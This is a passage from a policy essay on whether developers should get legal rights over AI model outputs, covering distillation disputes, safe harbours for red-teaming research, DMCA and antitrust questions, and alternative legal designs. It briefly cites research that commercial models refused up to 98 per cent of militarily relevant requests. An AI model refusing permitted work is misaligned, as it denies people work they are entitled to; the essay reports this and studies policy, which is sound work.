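Most of the evidence about a model's behaviour is its outputs. A researcher who reports that Claude gives dangerous advice has to quote some of it, and other scientists need the full set of answers to check the finding. A broad right in outputs would let Anthropic object to publication. A right that covered only the use of outputs for training would still make publication risky, because other people could train on the published answers and Anthropic could accuse the researcher of supplying the training data.

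Developers have used their existing powers against critics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Meta's Llama 2 licence ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

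None of these was a lawsuit against a safety researcher, and a company can suspend an account without owning the outputs. But developers have most reason to stop critics such as artists or newspapers who are gathering evidence for court. A right in outputs would give a developer a legal claim even against someone who got the evidence from another person and never opened an account.

### What researchers risk now

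Sen and colleagues note that all the major developers now treat using distillation to build a competing model as a breach of their terms. When it is unclear whether a research model competes with the model it was distilled from, the developer decides first, because it can close the researcher's account.

Longpre and colleagues examined seven developers and found that their terms also forbade much ordinary safety testing, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, researchers doing work in the public interest had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Many researchers preferred to study Meta's open-weight models, because they could run them on their own computers and had no account to lose. Others had an incentive to choose milder subjects than the ones that worried them most. This evidence comes from informal discussions among colleagues who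 do such research. As the group acknowledges, it excludes people who decided against doing the research, so it may understate how many were deterred.

They proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. The rules would usually require researchers to report problems promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The developer would also waive any terms that prohibited the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer independent review of applications and a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

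Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profit organisations decide who gets access. Each organisation would have its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer, and would be responsible for any misuse of them. The proposal predates the distillation dispute but would suit it well, because a developer could tell an identified university from an anonymous reseller without judging their prompts. The group recognised that the developer could still leave awkward organisations off the list of partners.

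### What followed the proposal

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after it saw an early draft, though some uncertainty remained about what this protected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which sets out the same proposal, reports that Cohere allowed people to test its API with deliberate attacks if they disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief by several of the same researchers, still reported that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

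Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people to get round technical locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions, refused one in 2024 for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, attributed the harm to companies' control of their platforms and not to this law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, had supported an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* saw some benefit in the decision, because the Copyright Office had clarified how the law applied to common research techniques. The Copyright Office issued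 its proposals for the next round of exemptions on 28 October 2026.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with people who find flaws in their software, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms, and supports researchers if someone else sues them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. Adoption is voluntary, so the companies most worried about criticism can stay out.

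CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control. OpenAI selects its outside testers and decides what work to commission, in some cases only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company, although it says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research as hacking, but HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

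Prosecutors' policies and developers' promises about their terms would give little protection against a new exclusive right. A prosecutor's policy does not stop a company from suing, and a developer's promise may not cover a right that did not exist when the developer made it. Legislators would have to write an exception into the law that created the right.

### How to word a research exception

An exception might read roughly like this:

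> A person does not infringe the right by collecting a model's outputs, publishing them or training a model on them in order to test, explain or report on the behaviour of an AI system, if that person uses no false identity and does not commercially exploit a model trained on the outputs. No contract may exclude this exception.

The wording protects people based on their purpose, so it would cover journalists and artists as well as universities. Longpre and colleagues draw on an earlier proposal for social media research, which also based protection on how people behave rather than who they are. A court would decide afterwards whether someone had met the conditions. The group thought this essential because Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to decide for themselves what counted as good faith.

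The ban on false identities would exclude the account networks that Anthropic described in February. It might also exclude a tester who uses an ordinary-looking account to check whether a developer gives known researchers special treatment. A legislature could allow such tests if the tester first registered the account with an independent body.

The sentence about contracts is necessary because a developer's terms could otherwise remove the right to do research. EU law already similarly lets research organisations carry out text and data mining even if the owner objects. Similar wording in H.R. 8283, the House bill on distillation, would protect a foreign university from sanctions for breaking a developer's terms.

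Publishing a student model's weights would cause the most argument. The draft would let a university distil Claude for an experiment and post the result, and a company could then try to build a product on it. Legislators could allow open publication of a model that only sorts text into harmful and harmless, since it could not replace Claude. They could also let researchers share a general-purpose student with other researchers on the same conditions. Other scientists could then check the work, and competitors would not get a free model.

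However, an exception would not reopen a closed account or reveal reasoning that the developer hides. Researchers would also need something like the technical safe harbour, and access to full reasoning traces would require a separate duty on developers to provide them.

### Europe's disclosure rule

A transparency rule could expose distillation without giving anyone ownership of outputs, and the EU already has one. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers must state whether they used AI-generated data that they or someone acting for them created, including through distillation, and name the general-purpose models on the market that produced it. A laboratory that trained on Claude's answers to its own prompts would therefore have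 to name Claude.

The duty covers open-weight models and foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, so it can apply to Moonshot as well as xAI. The Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine developers that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

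Under the template, developers write the summaries themselves and need not say how many tokens each teacher model supplied, so readers could not tell a small experiment from a campaign like Alibaba's. If a developer bought transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, it might list them as third-party data and describe them only in general terms. Model outputs that a developer gathered from the web would be hidden among the websites it copied.

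A laboratory that opened thousands of false accounts might also leave Claude out of its summary. But that omission would break a second law, and Anthropic could give the Commission its account records as evidence. Honest summaries would also help safety researchers, who could check a student model for its teacher's known weaknesses.

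## Narrower rules that could do the same work

A full exclusive right in outputs would restrict start-ups, universities and critics as well as the laboratories that developers complain about. Legislators could instead punish only deception, help developers coordinate their defenses, give them a claim against direct competitors, create a short-term right, or protect only weights. These designs would burden outsiders less, but most would also give developers less protection.

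### Penalties for deception

Congress could punish people who collect training data under false identities or return under a new name after a ban. American computer-fraud law probably already covers returning after a ban. A new offence could also cover using a false name on a first account. It could let courts award the value of the extracted data, which existing law probably doesn't allow. The developer would have to prove the deception and who was behind it, but not that it owned anything.

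Maldonado, who would require both account fraud and systematic extraction, wants explicit exceptions for open-source development, academic research and security testing. She also discusses the government's own conduct. The Defense Department wants models without usage policies that limit lawful military uses, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of militarily relevant requests. The department therefore has a reason to train models that refuse less. She considers distilling a lawfully bought model entirely different from fraud, and wants Congress to say so. An offence that required fraud would already make that distinction, but one based on a developer's terms might not.

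Such a law would do little against a laboratory in China, so it would probably raise investment only slightly. Anyone who got outputs without lying could still train on them. So could a buyer of transcripts, unless the law also covered buyers who knew the seller had obtained them by fraud. Researchers who used their own names would be safe.

### Sharing warnings between rivals

Several companies sell models of similar ability, so a distiller that one developer blocks can move to another. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane, lists information that developers could usefully exchange, including account details, network origins and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to find out that they received the same prompt without revealing it to each other.

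Suppose each of three developers has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a particular reseller within a month. A developer working alone would miss it 40 per cent of the time. If the three warned one another and their chances were independent, all three would miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because a trick that fools one developer often fools the others.

Antitrust law makes companies wary of such cooperation. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Warnings about fraudulent accounts would probably pass that test, but company lawyers can't be certain. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust law had made its members cautious even about discussing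 ways to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all. The law is probably not the only obstacle, since Just Security accepts that commercial and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Companies already share some information, and Anthropic's accusations in February rested partly on corroboration from other companies.

The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, the agencies began an inquiry into replacing them, according to the American Action Forum. Companies can ask either agency about a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

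In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Their statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so Congress passed an exemption in 2015. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would create a similar exemption for AI.

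The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed security risks. One is theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by entities they control, if it seriously threatens national security. The others include weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. After notifying the Justice Department, companies could also agree to delay or limit a model to reduce these risks. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose.

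Schnabel and Crane, who advised the sponsors, write in Just Security that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but the U.S. Senate text gives some reasons for doubt. Its express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies to information sharing but not to joint delays. The public could not see the notices of joint delays. The bill also offers no appeal to people whose account details the companies share, so a safety researcher whom Anthropic mistook for a distiller could lose accounts at OpenAI and Google in the same week. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring each developer to make its own decision about an account and hear appeals.

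Joint delays are more controversial than warnings. Supporters argue that restricting one advanced model achieves little if distillers can use a comparable one from another American company. But a joint restriction would also deny customers and independent testers access to all such models at once. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the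 name of safety.

The Chamber asked its experts about slowing the release of new capabilities, so their answers are little guide to warnings of fraud. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Congress could pass the information-sharing half of the bill alone. That would help most against distillers who move between developers, without changing honest customers' access. It might also improve testing. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, possibly because of antitrust concerns.

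### A claim against a competing copier

A limited misappropriation claim would let a developer sue someone who had neither signed its terms nor lied to it. The developer would have to prove that the defendant copied outputs systematically, used them to make a competing product, and seriously harmed its ability to recover its costs. Unlike an exclusive right, the claim would not let the developer sue a hospital for using a distilled model or a university for an experiment.

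Harm to cost recovery would be the hardest element to prove. In the earlier example, distillers matched a model only a month before an independent rival would have, so they cost the developer $105 million, but the training run would have lost money even without them. A court would need the developer's accounts, the defendant's training records and evidence about other competitors. It would also need time. Compulife's case over copied insurance quotes was still in the appeals court four years after the first appeal ruling, far longer than most models stay competitive.

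A developer that had already recovered its costs would normally lose. This would limit the claim to cases where protection might affect investment, but it would also weaken the incentive to invest, because a developer planning a training run could not know whether it would later win. The claim would therefore encourage less investment than an exclusive right, while leaving most of the spread of capabilities unrestricted.

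Legislators would also have to decide whether a free model counts as a competing product. A university that distilled Claude and published the weights would earn nothing, yet it could take as many customers from Anthropic as a company could. One solution is to let the university publish the model but make companies liable for selling services based on it. That would protect research while discouraging businesses from building on the model.

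European experience with similar claims is mixed. Fisher and colleagues report that Switzerland, which has no database right, protects databases mainly through unfair competition law, with limited success in the leading cases. Even so, the Swiss consultation on copyright reform in 2015 and 2016 showed no demand for a database right. Within the EU, national rules against "parasitism", or free-riding on another firm's work, vary so much that harmonising them might cost more than keeping the database right. An American version should therefore be a single federal claim that replaces state ones, so that developers can't choose the state with the most generous law.

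### A short registered right

Fisher and colleagues suggested a five-year term for the database right, renewable for makers who registered and deposited their databases. The same ideas could limit a right in model outputs. It would bind everyone but cover only registered models, which people could look up on a public list.

A developer can't register answers that its model has not yet written, so it would have to register the model and its release date. Depositing the weights with a public body would create another place to steal them from, so legislators could instead require developers to keep older models available to researchers. Registration would also filter out fewer claims than it would for databases, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would register it, while a small publisher might not bother. Fisher and colleagues themselves warned that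 companies might register strategically.

Five years is too long for most models. A five-year right granted in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would only be expiring now. If a model sells for 12 months, a longer right adds little to the developer's income and mostly restricts people who train on old outputs. Renewal makes sense for a database whose maker keeps correcting it, but developers usually replace their models. A single term of six to twelve months from release would fit the argument about lead time better. A distiller could collect answers during the term and start training the day it ended, but by then the developer would have had the intended lead.

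South Korea's database right, modelled on the EU's but shorter, lasts five years and has a full set of copyright-style exceptions. Fisher and colleagues found that Korean courts and lawyers were still working out what the right meant. They also recommended making the EU right's exceptions mandatory, because each member state had chosen its own. A right in outputs would need mandatory exceptions for research, criticism and testing from the start.

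A compulsory licence would require the developer to let others train on its outputs for a fee. The European Commission originally proposed such licences for databases whose contents nobody could obtain elsewhere, but member states including Germany and the Netherlands opposed them and the final directive left them out. An amended draft had excluded applicants who only wanted to save time, effort or money. The same condition would exclude most distillers, who usually want to save money, but not someone who needed one particular model's outputs to make something new.

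The fee would be hard to set. Fisher and colleagues summarise older objections from legal and economic writing, including that official price-setting is slow and that only the parties can agree on the right price. In December 1988 the Commission ordered three broadcasters to license their television listings to other publishers, and their appeals lasted until April 1995. A licence for a model's outputs would need a fixed rate, such as a multiple of the ordinary token price, if it were to be available while the model still mattered.

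If the right had a short term, exceptions and licences, it might modestly lengthen a developer's lead in countries that enforced it. It would still burden start-ups that train on datasets from the web, because they could not tell from a list of registered models which model produced a particular text.

### Protection for weights alone

Legislators could leave outputs unprotected and give developers a right to stop anyone from copying or running the weights of a closed model without permission. Trade-secret law already protects weights well until they leak, so the new right would matter mainly afterwards, when the developer could stop companies from running the weights and make hosting services remove them.

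Weights are also easier to define than outputs. The U.S. Senate bill lists copying weights separately from systematic querying to reproduce a model's abilities. The developer would have to show that the defendant's file came from the developer's own. Someone could disguise a stolen model by training it further, but judges could still compare its structure and parameters with the original, as the Beijing court did in Douyin's case.

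This right would affect few legitimate users. The law should exclude weights that developers have published themselves, or developers could use the right to enforce open-weight licences against people who never accepted them. It should also let researchers analyse leaked weights, provided they don't distribute them, because the weights may be the only evidence of something a developer has concealed.

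This design would probably do little to increase investment, because another civil claim would deter few thieves. It would not stop distillation, developers' main complaint, but it would burden outsiders less than any other new exclusive right.

### An expiry date and a planned evaluation

Any of these laws could be written to expire unless Congress renewed it. The antitrust exemption for sharing cyberattack information had an expiry date, and Sokhansanj reported in July that Congress had extended the exemption through 30 September 2026 while considering a longer renewal. The AI bill has neither an expiry date nor a required review. The EU kept its database right after reviewing it, though no one had proved that it worked. With an expiry date, supporters would have to produce evidence to keep the law.

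Developers could object that a right that might soon expire gives them little reason to invest. Congress could answer this by letting models registered before the expiry date keep their full term. If that term were 12 months, every right would end within a year of that date. Abolishing the EU right would take much longer if existing owners kept their protection until it ran out, as Fisher and colleagues thought they should.

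The evaluation needs data from before the law starts. Fisher and colleagues had little to work with, and the main directory of databases gave the first year of publication for only 4.3 per cent of its entries. Before a right in outputs took effect, each large developer could report confidentially:

- what it spent on each recent model, and its monthly margin before and after rivals matched it;
- the training runs it plans for the next two years and their budgets;
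- the amount of extraction it has detected and what it spends on defences.

Officials would also need to survey start-ups and universities about projects they cancelled and access they lost, because developers' accounts would not show those losses.

Developers might understate their spending plans so that later spending looked like an effect of the law. Auditors could check the plans against existing contracts for chips and computing power. A harder problem is that only a few companies train frontier models, so in a before-and-after comparison a general boom could easily look like an effect of protection. Congress could first protect a limited class of models, such as those released after a certain date or made by smaller developers, and compare them with unprotected models. It could also specify in advance what result would justify renewal, for example that a longer lead over competitors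 produced training runs worth more than the projects lost elsewhere. A three-year term would cover several generations of models.

| Design | Whom it binds | What someone must prove | Investment | Spread of capabilities | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for deception | People who use false identities or evade bans | Deception in order to extract | Small gain | Slows covert distillation only | Little effect on researchers who use their own names |
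| Antitrust safe harbour for warnings | Nobody new; developers may cooperate | Good faith and a security purpose, if someone sues | Small to moderate gain through better defences | Slows distillers who move between developers | Joint tests become easier, but mistaken bans could spread |
| Limited misappropriation claim | Competitors, even without a contract | Systematic copying, a competing product and serious harm to cost recovery | Uncertain gain, because cases are hard to win | Slows direct substitutes | Mostly safe, if free research models don't count as competitors |
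| Short registered right | Everyone, for registered models | Registration and use of protected outputs during the term | Modest gain if the term matches the model's commercial life | Slows all training on new outputs for months | Depends on mandatory exceptions |
| Right in weights alone | Anyone who copies or runs a closed model's weights | That the file came from the developer's model | Small gain | Slows the use of leaked models, not distillation | Little effect, with an exception for analysing leaks |
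| Full exclusive right in outputs | Everyone | Use of protected outputs | Possibly the largest gain, but unproven | Slows the most uses, mainly where courts can enforce it | Greatest risk to researchers and critics |
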